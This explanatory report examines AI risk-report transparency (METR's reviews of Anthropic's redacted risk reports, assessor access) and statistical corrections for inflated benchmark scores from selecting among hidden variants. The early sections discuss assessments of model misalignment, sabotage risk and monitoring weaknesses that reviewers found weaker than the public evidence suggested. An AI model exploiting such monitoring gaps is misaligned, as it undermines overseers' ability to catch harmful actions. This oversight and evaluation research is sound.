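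Public release is also too late to start safety testing if staff use a model first. METR argued in 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing just before release is not enough. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers an unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5 model.

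That report assessed models as of 15 July, so it doesn't cover anything Anthropic finished later. When a test measures a rate, a mismatch between the tested and released models can be as serious as the one on Arena, where Meta's Llama 4 score came from a variant that users couldn't download. A developer who changes a model after testing can rerun a fixed part of the test on the final version. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier results don't describe the released model, and the developer needs to repeat the whole test.

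### What Anthropic's public report left out

Developers also choose which results and examples to publish. Anthropic wrote two versions of its August risk report, an internal one and a redacted public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. *Misalignment* means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend.

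Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

After reading the withheld examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring, the checks meant to catch harmful actions by models, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, also notes that specific monitoring weaknesses appear only in the unredacted report.

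Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed list of weaknesses could help someone exploit them. But a public reader who doesn't know that examples are missing will overestimate the monitoring. The reviewers partly corrected this by stating in which direction the withheld evidence had changed their view, without describing the evidence. They couldn't correct for anything Anthropic had left out of the internal report, because that report was their only source.

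Public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

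Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey about the use of its models, and METR (2026) found that the survey summary had counted one missing answer as negative. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

Redaction doesn't always mislead. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. It concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Such comparisons are useful because readers can't tell from the public text alone whether a cut hides a trade secret or a bad result.

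### Access for outside assessors

The October review was relatively light. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader terms for later work, giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work with company equipment and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

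In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire study how models work and behave.

| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's team at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
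| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic could redact any part | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | A veto could block publication | No general veto to block publication | OpenAI can request one |

An assessor that is free to publish its findings may still rely on evidence the developer chose. According to Brinsa, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions in an assessment of research speed that ran from August to October, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. It neither requested nor received access to run those models itself, so it analysed scores that Anthropic had produced. OpenAI's influence begins with the agreed scope, which determines what questions an assessor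 can investigate.

Each published assessment should state who chose the model version and who selected the logs. An assessor with access to all the logs can take a random sample. If the company instead provides a folder of transcripts, the assessor can check their contents but can't tell how the company chose them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Most of its team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

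The benchmark part of that estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Estimates based on other assumptions about task difficulty ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Outsiders can't repeat the whole analysis with a different selection of models because they can't see all the evidence.

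*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough for this role. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what the company writes. But an assessor that could lose its access is still under pressure, and a legal right of access would address that better than a voluntary agreement.

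### The dispute over confidentiality

Anthropic argues for confidentiality because some safety evidence could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives assessors the evidence and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work on research speed harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument has some force for anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast.

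The main reply, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), is that the science of controlling advanced AI is too immature for outsiders to rely on an assessor's verdict. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that published evidence would let companies copy safety methods that work, let scientists without a financial stake in faster development reach their own conclusions, and help everyone identify assessors who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR withheld its own prompts from a report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

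Companies have a much stronger case for keeping a training method secret than for withholding the number of failures, versions or runs. A company can withhold the transcript of a monitoring failure and still report that its monitor missed, say, 7 of 200 randomly chosen test cases. It can also usually state which versions it tested and how many times it ran each one without helping a competitor much. If the number of versions is sensitive, an assessor can check the full list and publish whether the reported result was the highest, the average or something else.

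### What the reporting rules require

STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It recommends that developers state which model versions they tested and how these relate to the released one, explain how they elicited the model's abilities, and report the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. These details help readers tell whether a score is a maximum or an average. But STREAM applies only to the evaluations in a report, so readers may not learn about any that the developer left out. They could find such omissions by comparing the report with a preregistered list of tests.

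The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires its signatories to test for the most serious risks in ways that elicit a model's abilities at least as well as realistic misusers could. They must also generally bring in independent outside evaluators. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any other runs that materially affect the risk assessment. Signatories must supply more random samples if the office asks.

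Random samples stop a developer from illustrating a test with only its most reassuring transcripts, but five are too few to measure how often a behaviour occurs. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, five random samples will contain no misbehaviour 59% of the time. The code doesn't specify a number of attempts for every test, and the public may see only a summary of the report with sensitive material removed.

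In its joint guidance, NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, asks for a log of prompt changes. In a capability test, an evaluator can also use this log to see how much effort the strongest result took and judge whether a real attacker would be likely to try as hard.

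## Correcting a score when every candidate was recorded

A complete log of candidates lets an evaluator correct the winning score after selection. The most useful log is a table of scores with a row for each question and a column for each candidate, including those the developer never submitted. A statistician can use this table to estimate how much of the winning score was luck. The simplest remedy is to retest the winner on new questions, which doesn't require the other candidates' scores.

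### Rescoring the winner on fresh data

Suppose a developer tests ten models on 500 questions and the best scores 73%. The evaluator freezes that model, draws 500 new questions from the same source and runs the model on them once. The new score is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy, no matter how many models the developer tried. Its 95% margin of error is about four points either way, and halving it would take 2,000 new questions instead of 500.

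The evaluator should report the new score alone, since averaging it with the original 73% would keep half of the inflation. Rescoring the top three models and reporting the best of them would start a new selection.

New questions can also be harder than the old ones, which would lower the winner's score for a reason other than luck. The evaluator can check by running all ten models on the new set. If their average falls from 70% to 68% while the winner falls from 73% to 68%, the new set is about two points harder, and the winner's other three points were probably luck.

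### Splitting the questions

An evaluator who can't get new questions can split the old ones at random, choose the winner on one part and score it on the other. This also works after the evaluation has been run, provided the choice follows a mechanical rule such as "take the highest score" and the developer built no candidate in response to the test.

Halving a 500-question test raises the standard error of the reported score from about 2 points to 2.9. It also makes choosing a weaker model more likely. If two models have true accuracies of 70% and 72% and independent errors, the weaker one is chosen about 24% of the time with 500 questions and about 31% of the time with 250. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls the resulting loss *regret*, meaning the difference in true value between the best candidate and the one chosen. The paper is about commercial experiments, but the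 same arithmetic applies.

*Cross-fitting* recovers some of the lost precision. The evaluator chooses a model using the first half of the test and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. This average estimates how well the rule "take the top scorer on half the test" performs, so if the halves pick different models, it is not a score for either one.

Sometimes the log holds only each candidate's total score, so the evaluator can't divide the questions. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), a review of methods for this kind of problem, describes a substitute called *data thinning*. In the version that makes both resulting scores equally precise, the evaluator draws a random number for each candidate from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard error as the candidate's score. Adding that number to the score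 gives a score for choosing the winner, and subtracting it gives a score for reporting. If a model scored 73% and its random number is 2 percentage points, the evaluator uses 75% when picking the winner and reports 71% if that model wins.

The two numbers have independent errors, and each is as noisy as a score from half the test. The method requires that the errors be roughly normal and that their standard error be known. If the candidates answered the same questions, the random numbers must also have the same correlations as the scores' errors.

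### RULER

Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation without setting any questions aside. Their method, the Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER), builds many imitation leaderboards from the real one and measures how much luck raises the winners' scores. For a benchmark with N tasks, it works as follows.

1. Draw m tasks at random from the table of marks, where m is smaller than N and the same task can come up more than once. Each task brings the marks of every model with it.
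2. Rank the models on those m tasks and take the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full test from its score on the m tasks.
4. Repeat thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N) and subtract the result from the published top score.

Step 5 is necessary because a shorter test inflates the score more. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9. For a test of 500 tasks, m is therefore 268 and the multiplier is 0.73.

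The usual *bootstrap*, a standard technique for estimating uncertainty, would draw 500 tasks for each resample. This works badly when models are nearly tied. If two models are equally good but one scored two points higher by luck, resamples of 500 tasks tend to preserve that lead, so the same model wins too often and the method underestimates the effect of luck. Smaller resamples add enough noise to outweigh an accidental lead, although very small ones would outweigh real leads too.

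On the SWE-bench Verified list of 173 entries, RULER lowers the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. It also records how often each entry takes each rank in the resamples. Each of the two leaders came first about 30% of the time, and the third-placed entry came first 26% of the time. The benchmark can't determine the order of the thirteen entries in the leading group.

Seven of the 13 record-setting gains in 2025 were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. That is a reason to doubt small records, but it doesn't show that those seven were luck, because the correction applies to the leaders of the final list, and earlier leaders had fewer rivals. Comparing each new record-holder with the previous one task by task would test more directly whether the gain was luck.

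Xu and colleagues checked the method on 14 benchmarks. They split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, picked the leader on one half and rescored it on the other. The leaders' original scores were off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. The correction worked less well on some benchmarks. On a set of 50 instruction-following tasks, the error fell only from 7.8 points to 3.2, and on 50 airline customer-service tasks, the method turned an overstatement of 4.4 points into an understatement of 1.6.

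RULER assumes that the pool of models is fixed and the tasks are drawn independently from a wider population. It allows any correlation between models on the same task. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, so they are probably not independent, but allowing for correlation between tasks from the same project barely changed the size of the correction. On a telecom benchmark with three categories of task, allowing for correlation within each category raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points.

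The mathematical guarantee also assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. Real models don't fall into such groups, and RULER can overcorrect when one model is far ahead. In the earlier example of two models ten points apart, the inflation was about 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted 0.18 points.

The size of the correction also depends on m. On SWE-bench Verified, reducing m from 268 to 12 raises the first-place correction from 1.1 points to 1.9. The 0.9 reported for the tied leaders is the average of the corrections for first and second place. In simulations, the larger m was nearly as accurate as any other choice unless all the models were tied.

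A correction based on a table of published entries can account only for the luck in ranking those entries. If the developer of a leading entry had privately tried twenty variants on the same tasks, the table would also need a column for each variant. Without those columns, the correction would usually be too small.

### SIREN

Developers who tune prompts often end up with a shortlist of good ones. SIREN, from Zhang and colleagues, estimates how well such a shortlist will perform on new questions.

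1. The developer finishes tuning and freezes the shortlist.
2. The evaluator takes a set of questions that the tuning never used and divides it at random into two halves.
3. On the first half, the evaluator scores every candidate and gives higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. On the second half, the evaluator scores the candidates again and takes the weighted average.
5. The evaluator repeats this for ten random divisions and averages the results.

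To get a confidence interval, the evaluator randomly changes how much each question counts and records how far the estimate moves, repeating this 2,000 times. The calculation includes each question's effect on both the weights and the scores. It doesn't require rerunning the search, which would take the most compute.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro, with eleven language models and four tuning budgets. They tuned prompts with random search and with the DSPy toolkit. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between each method's score and a reference value computed from 100,000 random divisions of the questions. The middle column is for the method that, in each of ten divisions, picks one winner on the first half of the questions and scores it on the second.

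| Questions and tuner | Winner's own score | Winner scored on the other half | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

These gaps are partly systematic, because the reference value follows SIREN's own weighting rule. SIREN weights each candidate in proportion to e^(score/τ), with scores running from 0 to 1. The *temperature* τ controls how strongly the weights favour high-scoring candidates, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 1. At that setting, a candidate scoring 80% gets a weight of 0.55 against 0.45 for one scoring 60%. SIREN therefore estimates something close to the shortlist's unweighted average accuracy, which is what users would get if the developer deployed a candidate almost at random.

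A company that deploys only its top candidate should usually expect better than that. In the middle column, no candidate is scored on the questions used to choose it, so luck in the selection can't raise the score. For mathematics with random search, the winner still beats the reference by 2.25 points, so most of the 3.06-point gap probably comes from better prompts. For law with DSPy, almost all of the one-point gap disappears.

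Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias they report can include both estimation error and a difference in reporting rules. An evaluator who wants the deployed winner's accuracy should lower τ or use a plain split. At a τ of 0.01, a candidate with a five-point lead gets about 150 times the weight of its rival. But in simulations with nearly tied candidates, SIREN's smooth weighting produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the target 93.7% to 96.0% of the time, compared with 89.8% for intervals based on picking a single winner.

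SIREN's target also differs from θ(B), the average performance of the whole tuning procedure. SIREN takes one finished search as given, so it can't show how much the result would vary if the developer searched again.

### Conditional inference

*Conditional inference* uses every question both to choose a model and to score it, then adjusts the confidence interval because the model was chosen for having the highest score. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed it for this problem in *Inference on Winners* (2024), and Neufeld and colleagues explain the calculation.

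Suppose the winner scored x, the runner-up scored l, and the winner's score has standard error s. The winner could hold first place only with a score above l. If its true accuracy is μ, the chance of a score of at least x, given that the score is above l, is

[1 − Φ((x − μ)/s)] / [1 − Φ((l − μ)/s)]

The 95% interval runs from the μ that makes this chance 2.5% to the μ that makes it 97.5%. Its width depends heavily on the winner's lead. The intervals below are for a winner that scored 77%, assuming each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of two points.

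| Runner-up's score (%) | 95% interval for the winner (%) |
|---|---|
| 71 | 72.9 to 80.9 |
| 76 | 62 to 80.6 |
| 76.8 | 3 to 79.1 |

The ordinary interval is 73.1% to 80.9%, so the correction hardly matters when the winner leads by six points. When the lead is 0.2 points, the corrected interval is too wide to be useful. A much weaker model that beat 76.8% would also have scored just above it, so a score of 77% does little to rule out a much weaker model. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the average width of such intervals is infinite.

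Such intervals are worth accepting because they remain valid whichever candidate won. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which one candidate was better than all the others by four standard errors. They widened every candidate's 90% interval so that all the intervals would contain their true values together at least 90% of the time. The winner's widened interval contained its true value in 98% of contests overall, but in only 81% of those that a weaker candidate won. Ordinary 90% intervals never contained the winner's true value when a weaker candidate won. Both kinds of interval are therefore most likely to mislead a buyer who has chosen the wrong model.

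Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also offer a hybrid method that stops the interval from growing without limit. It builds a wide interval that would hold for all the candidates at once, then applies the conditional calculation inside it. The hybrid interval contains the winner's true score 95% of the time over all possible winners, but this isn't guaranteed for each winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid still needs normal errors with correlations that are known or can be estimated.

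Another way to shorten the intervals is to randomize the choice. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) pick the winner by a lottery that strongly favours high scores. The evaluator knows the lottery's odds and can correct for them exactly. In their simulated example, standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as the lottery's. Splitting the data gave intervals closer in length to the lottery's but chose noticeably worse candidates. The original choice has to be made by lottery, so the method can't help once a developer has taken the top-scoring candidate.

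### Shrinking scores towards the average

*Shrinkage* replaces each score with a value closer to the average of all the candidates:

corrected score = average + w × (score − average)

The weight w is t² / (t² + s²), where t is the spread of the candidates' true accuracies. This is the share of a lead that comes from quality, as in the earlier calculation of real gain and inflation. The evaluator can't observe t directly, but can estimate t² by subtracting s² from the variance of the observed scores, which is about t² + s². If the result is negative, the evaluator sets t to zero.

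In the first test of the ten identical models, for example, the scores have a mean of 70 and a variance of about 16. The standard error of 4.6 points gives an s² of 21, which is more than the observed variance, so the estimate of t is zero and so is w. Shrinkage therefore moves Model 6's score from 77% to 70%, its true accuracy.

Shrinkage lowers a score too much when one candidate really is exceptional. If nine of the ten models had a true accuracy of 70% and the tenth had 85%, w would be about 0.52, and a score of 85% for the tenth would shrink to between 78% and 79%. Berman and colleagues warn of this error. They also warn that the estimate of t is unreliable when there are few candidates.

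If the candidates answered the same questions, the evaluator should replace s² with (1 − r)s², where r is the correlation between the errors in their scores. Shrinkage can't remove luck that raised every score equally, because that luck also raised the average.

Unlike conditional inference, shrinkage gives a definite estimate even when the top two candidates are nearly tied, but it assumes the candidates are similar enough for their average to be informative. That assumption is reasonable for ten training runs of one model, but much less so for a public leaderboard, where old and weak entries increase the estimated spread and make small differences between the leaders look real.

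### Choosing a correction

| What the evaluator has | Correction | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same source | Rescore the winner | That model's accuracy |
| Enough old questions to divide | Choose on one part, score on the other | Accuracy of the model chosen on the first part |
| Every candidate's mark on every question | RULER | Average accuracy of whichever model comes first |
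| A tuned shortlist and unused questions | SIREN | Accuracy of a weighted mix of the shortlist |
| Total scores, with a clear winner | Conditional interval | A range for that winner's accuracy |
| Total scores for many similar candidates | Shrinkage | Likely accuracy of each candidate |

Evaluators should use fresh data when they can get it, because it requires the fewest assumptions. To compare the alternatives, Xu and colleagues simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true accuracies. Their split-based correction divides the tasks in half 200 times, averages the drop in score from one half to the other, and scales that average down for the full test. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error, which counts both overestimates and underestimates.

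| Correction | Average overstatement left (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| RULER | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Bootstrap with all the tasks | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Split-based | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |

Splitting removed the most bias, and RULER came closest to the truth on a typical leaderboard. Shrinkage removed only 22% of the bias, probably because the 173 entries differed widely. Even RULER's typical error is above 1.5 points. It subtracts the average winner's luck, but one winner may have had three points of luck and another none, and only new questions can show how much a particular winner had.

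The best correction also depends on the decision. Berman and colleagues compared many methods in simulations and found none that was best for every purpose. When the leading candidate was far ahead, its uncorrected score did well. Someone who only needs to pick a model should rank the candidates on all the data and skip the correction. Someone deciding whether to replace a product already in use needs an unbiased estimate and a narrow interval. Removing the bias can widen the interval so much that the winner no longer clearly beats the existing product.

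### Candidates built from test feedback

Corrections that reuse the test questions fail when the developer used scores on those questions to build new candidates. The developer who reached 100% on the 500-question coin-flip test built candidates this way, and the final candidate's accuracy on new coin flips is still 50%.

Suppose the developer logged all 501 submissions and gave the evaluator the full table of marks. If the evaluator splits the questions into halves, the last candidate scores 100% on both. It also scores 100% in every RULER resample, as it does on the full test, so the correction is close to zero. Shrinkage lowers the score by less than one point, because the submissions range from about 50% to 100% and that spread looks like real differences in quality.

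All three calculations treat the candidates as fixed and vary only the questions. But with different questions, this developer would have received different feedback and built different candidates. If a program ran the search, the evaluator could rerun the entire search on other questions, as in the replays of agents' analyses. SIREN works for prompts that a developer tuned step by step only because its questions weren't used in the tuning. The coin-flip candidate would score near 50% on 500 new questions.

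## Judging a claim when the number of hidden tries is unknown

A reader told that a new model beats a rival by five points usually has two published scores and no record of the versions the developer tested and dropped. RULER and similar corrections need those versions' scores, so the reader can't use them. The reader can still work out how many hidden tries it would take for luck to explain the lead.

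The calculation uses the *standardised margin*, which is the lead divided by its standard error. Suppose two models each score about 70% on the same 500 questions and their errors correlate at 0.5. The standard error of the lead is then 2.05 points, so a lead of about 5.3 points gives a standardised margin of 2.61.

### The file drawer

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal studied a similar problem in his 1979 paper *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. In the extreme case, journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers. Rosenthal asked how many unpublished studies with no effect would overturn a published finding.

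Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, set out the calculation. To combine k studies, a statistician adds up their standardised results, or z values, and divides by √k. If N hidden studies average zero, they leave the sum unchanged but raise the divisor to √(k + N). The combined result falls to 1.645, the usual 5% threshold, when

N = (sum of the z values)² / 1.645² − k

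If five studies each have a z of 2, the z values sum to 10, so N is 100/2.706 − 5, or about 32. Rosenthal considered a finding fairly safe if N was above 5k + 10, which is 35 here, so this finding falls just short.

The weak point is the assumption that the hidden studies average zero. If researchers hid them because they failed, their average will be below zero when there is no real effect. Iyengar and Greenhouse (1988), in *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem*, argued for modelling the selection itself. Their version of the formula assumes that the hidden studies all fell below the threshold, which gives them an average of about −0.11. Only 19 such studies would overturn the five published ones.

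Neither formula fits a leaderboard, because both average the hidden results with the published ones, while a developer publishes only the highest score. The reader therefore needs to know how often the best of k variants would lead by the observed margin if none were truly better than the rival.

### A higher threshold for more tries

If a model is exactly as good as its rival, one try gives a standardised margin above 1.645 5% of the time. With k tries, the chance that at least one exceeds a given threshold is at most k times the chance for a single try. The *Bonferroni correction* therefore divides the 5% by k and raises the threshold to match. For 27 tries, the number of private variants that Singh and colleagues attributed to Meta on Arena, the allowed chance of a false win per try is 0.185%, and the threshold is 2.90.

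In the 500-question example, the lead a developer needs rises from 3.4 points for one try to 5.9 points for 27. A lead of 2.61 standard errors is large enough for one try but not for 27. A single try has a 0.45% chance of producing a lead that large by luck, so the claim holds up after correction for up to 11 tries.

McCloskey and Michaillat (2020) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* that a fixed correction can also encourage more searching. If a leaderboard set its threshold at 2.90 for everyone, a developer could test 100 independent variants and have a 17% chance of a false win. McCloskey and Michaillat model a researcher who keeps collecting new samples until one gives a significant result or a deadline arrives. They then choose the threshold that keeps false findings at 5% given this behaviour. Using evidence on how studies proceed in the social and medical sciences,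 they get 2.31, close to the Bonferroni threshold for five tries.

That number is probably too low for AI developers. It depends on how many studies a researcher can finish before the deadline, and testing another variant of a model usually takes far less time than running another medical study.

### Variants that resemble each other

The Bonferroni correction is safe for any set of variants, but it is too strict when they are nearly identical, because 27 copies with the same errors give a developer no more chances than one copy would. Yang and Chen calculate how much the threshold can fall when the variants are similar. They assume the developer tests k variants, submits the one with the best score, and compares it with a fixed rival.

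Measure each score in units of its own standard error. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two variants, and b the correlation between a variant's error and the rival's. If no variant is truly better than the rival, a large lead is most likely when all of them are exactly as good as the rival. In that case, the chance that the best variant leads by more than m is

P(lead > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − r))^k]

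where G is a normally distributed number with mean zero and variance 1 + r − 2b.

G is the luck that affects every variant's lead equally. It includes the variants' shared luck and the luck of the rival, whose single score they are all compared with. Once G is fixed, only each variant's independent luck remains, with variance 1 − r. The term Φ(…) is then the chance that one variant's lead stays below m, and its kth power is the chance that all k do. Subtracting this power from one gives the chance that at least one lead exceeds m, and averaging over G accounts for all possible values of this luck. Dividing m by √(2(1 − b)) gives the standardised margin.

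With b at 0.5, the thresholds for 27 variants are as follows.

| Correlation between variants | Margin needed | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 |
| No assumption (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |

Twenty-seven variants therefore act like 5 to 19 independent ones over this range of correlations. Trying more variants also gains less when they are similar. At a correlation of 0.9, going from 10 variants to 100 raises the threshold only from 2.08 to 2.37, versus 2.57 to 3.28 for independent tries.

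### Reading a sensitivity curve

An outsider knows neither k nor r, so Yang and Chen take the published margin and calculate, for each possible r, the largest k at which luck would produce such a margin no more than 5% of the time. Plotting these values of k against r gives a *sensitivity curve*.

Suppose the curve shows that a claim is "certified for up to 17 hidden variants if they correlate at least 0.56". The lead is then good evidence that the developer has a better model than the rival, provided that the developer tried at most 17 variants, counting the one it submitted, and every pair correlated at 0.56 or more. The curve doesn't show how many variants the developer actually tried.

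The condition applies to every pair because an average can be misleading. Twenty near-copies and one very different model have a high average correlation, but the different model still gives the developer a second real chance at a lucky score.

The following curve is for the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The model's standardised margin was 2.61. The formula also needs the standard error and b. Yang and Chen had to estimate both from published answers, so the last column allows for errors in those estimates.

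| Lowest correlation between variants | Variants allowed, estimates taken as exact | Variants allowed, with estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

If the developer tried 27 variants, every pair of them would have to correlate at 0.849 or more for the claim to hold up with estimation error included. In each of 12 families of related public models, the least similar pair correlated at 0.792 or less. A developer's private variants could still be more alike. Nobody has shown that this developer tried 27 variants, and Yang and Chen use the number only for reference.

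### An audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen checked 394 claims from the same leaderboard that a model was better than the next-ranked model from another organisation. For 391 of them, the margin was below 1.645, so the claim lacked statistical support even if each developer had tried only one model. The median margin was 0.17. If two models were equally good, a given one of them would lead by at least that much 43% of the time.

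The correction matters only for the other three claims. With 27 tries and a correlation of at least 0.56, two of them are no longer supported. The formula doesn't apply to the third at that correlation because the rival's errors were too similar to the model's, but the claim's margin of 3.26 passes the Bonferroni correction. On the leaderboard's second version, a claim with a margin of 3.01 passed every form of the test.

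Neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to have similar scores, so the audit doesn't show that larger gaps are unreliable. An unsupported claim may still be true. But on a crowded leaderboard, ordinary sampling noise is enough to make most one-place differences meaningless, even if no one hid a variant.

### Which correlation to use

For a claim that passes the first test, the result can depend on how the reader measures r. In the family of five small models described earlier, the variants' errors correlated at 0.90 across all questions pooled and at 0.46 on the score that decided the ranking. For 27 variants, the threshold is about 2.2 when r is 0.90 and about 2.7 when r is 0.46, so a margin of 2.61 would pass with the pooled correlation and fail with the other. The correlation on the ranked score is the right one to use, because luck in that score determines which variant the developer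 submits.

The reader must also decide whether a new test would cover the same subjects. Letting the MMLU subjects vary doubled the family's correlation on the ranked score, which by itself would lower the threshold. But it also raised the correlation between the leaderboard's top model and its rival from 0.57 to 0.76. If we treat the estimates as exact, the correlation between variants required for the claim to hold after 27 tries rose from 0.69 to 0.86.

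On Arena, the correction for hidden tries has to be nearly as strict as it would be for independent tries, because each variant collects its own votes. Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between the scores of models from the same developer.

The curve is invalid for every r if the developer used leaderboard scores to build new variants. Yang and Chen had no complete record of private candidates for any claim, so they couldn't rule this out for any of them. They suggest that leaderboard operators ask each developer for the number of candidates and for a record showing that the developer fixed the set before seeing any scores, since the number alone wouldn't prove that.

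Passing the test also means only that at least one of the developer's variants is truly better than the rival, and that variant may not be the one submitted. The same threshold still caps at 5% the overall chance of approving a submitted model that is no better than the rival.

### What silence implies

A developer that doesn't say how many variants it tried may have something to hide. In economics, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) examines when buyers can draw that conclusion about a seller who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. If buyers can tell when the seller is withholding something, they assume the worst, and the seller does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

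Suppose four companies have each tested a model and measured accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Buyers know that each company has a result but don't know what it is.

1. If all four stay silent, buyers expect 75% from each. The companies with 90% and 80% gain by publishing.
2. Buyers now expect 65% from a silent company, so the one with 70% publishes too.
3. Only the company with 60% is left, and buyers correctly infer its result from its silence.

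This process is called *unravelling*. Milgrom's proof covers any number of possible results. A seller hides a result only if buyers will then think at least as well of the product as they would after seeing it. But buyers who understand the seller's strategy are right on average, so hiding can't make them too optimistic in some cases without making them too pessimistic in others, and in those other cases the seller would have published.

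The argument fails when buyers can't tell whether a result exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't help competitors. One reason is that investors can't be sure the managers have any information.

Suppose four more companies have never tested their models, whose true accuracies are also 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. If the tested companies with 70% and 60% stay silent, buyers see six silent companies with an average accuracy of (300 + 70 + 60)/6, or 71.7%. The tested company with 70% now looks slightly better by hiding its result, and the one with 60% gains almost 12 points. The untested companies look worse as a group, because buyers would have expected 75% from them if no company hid its result.

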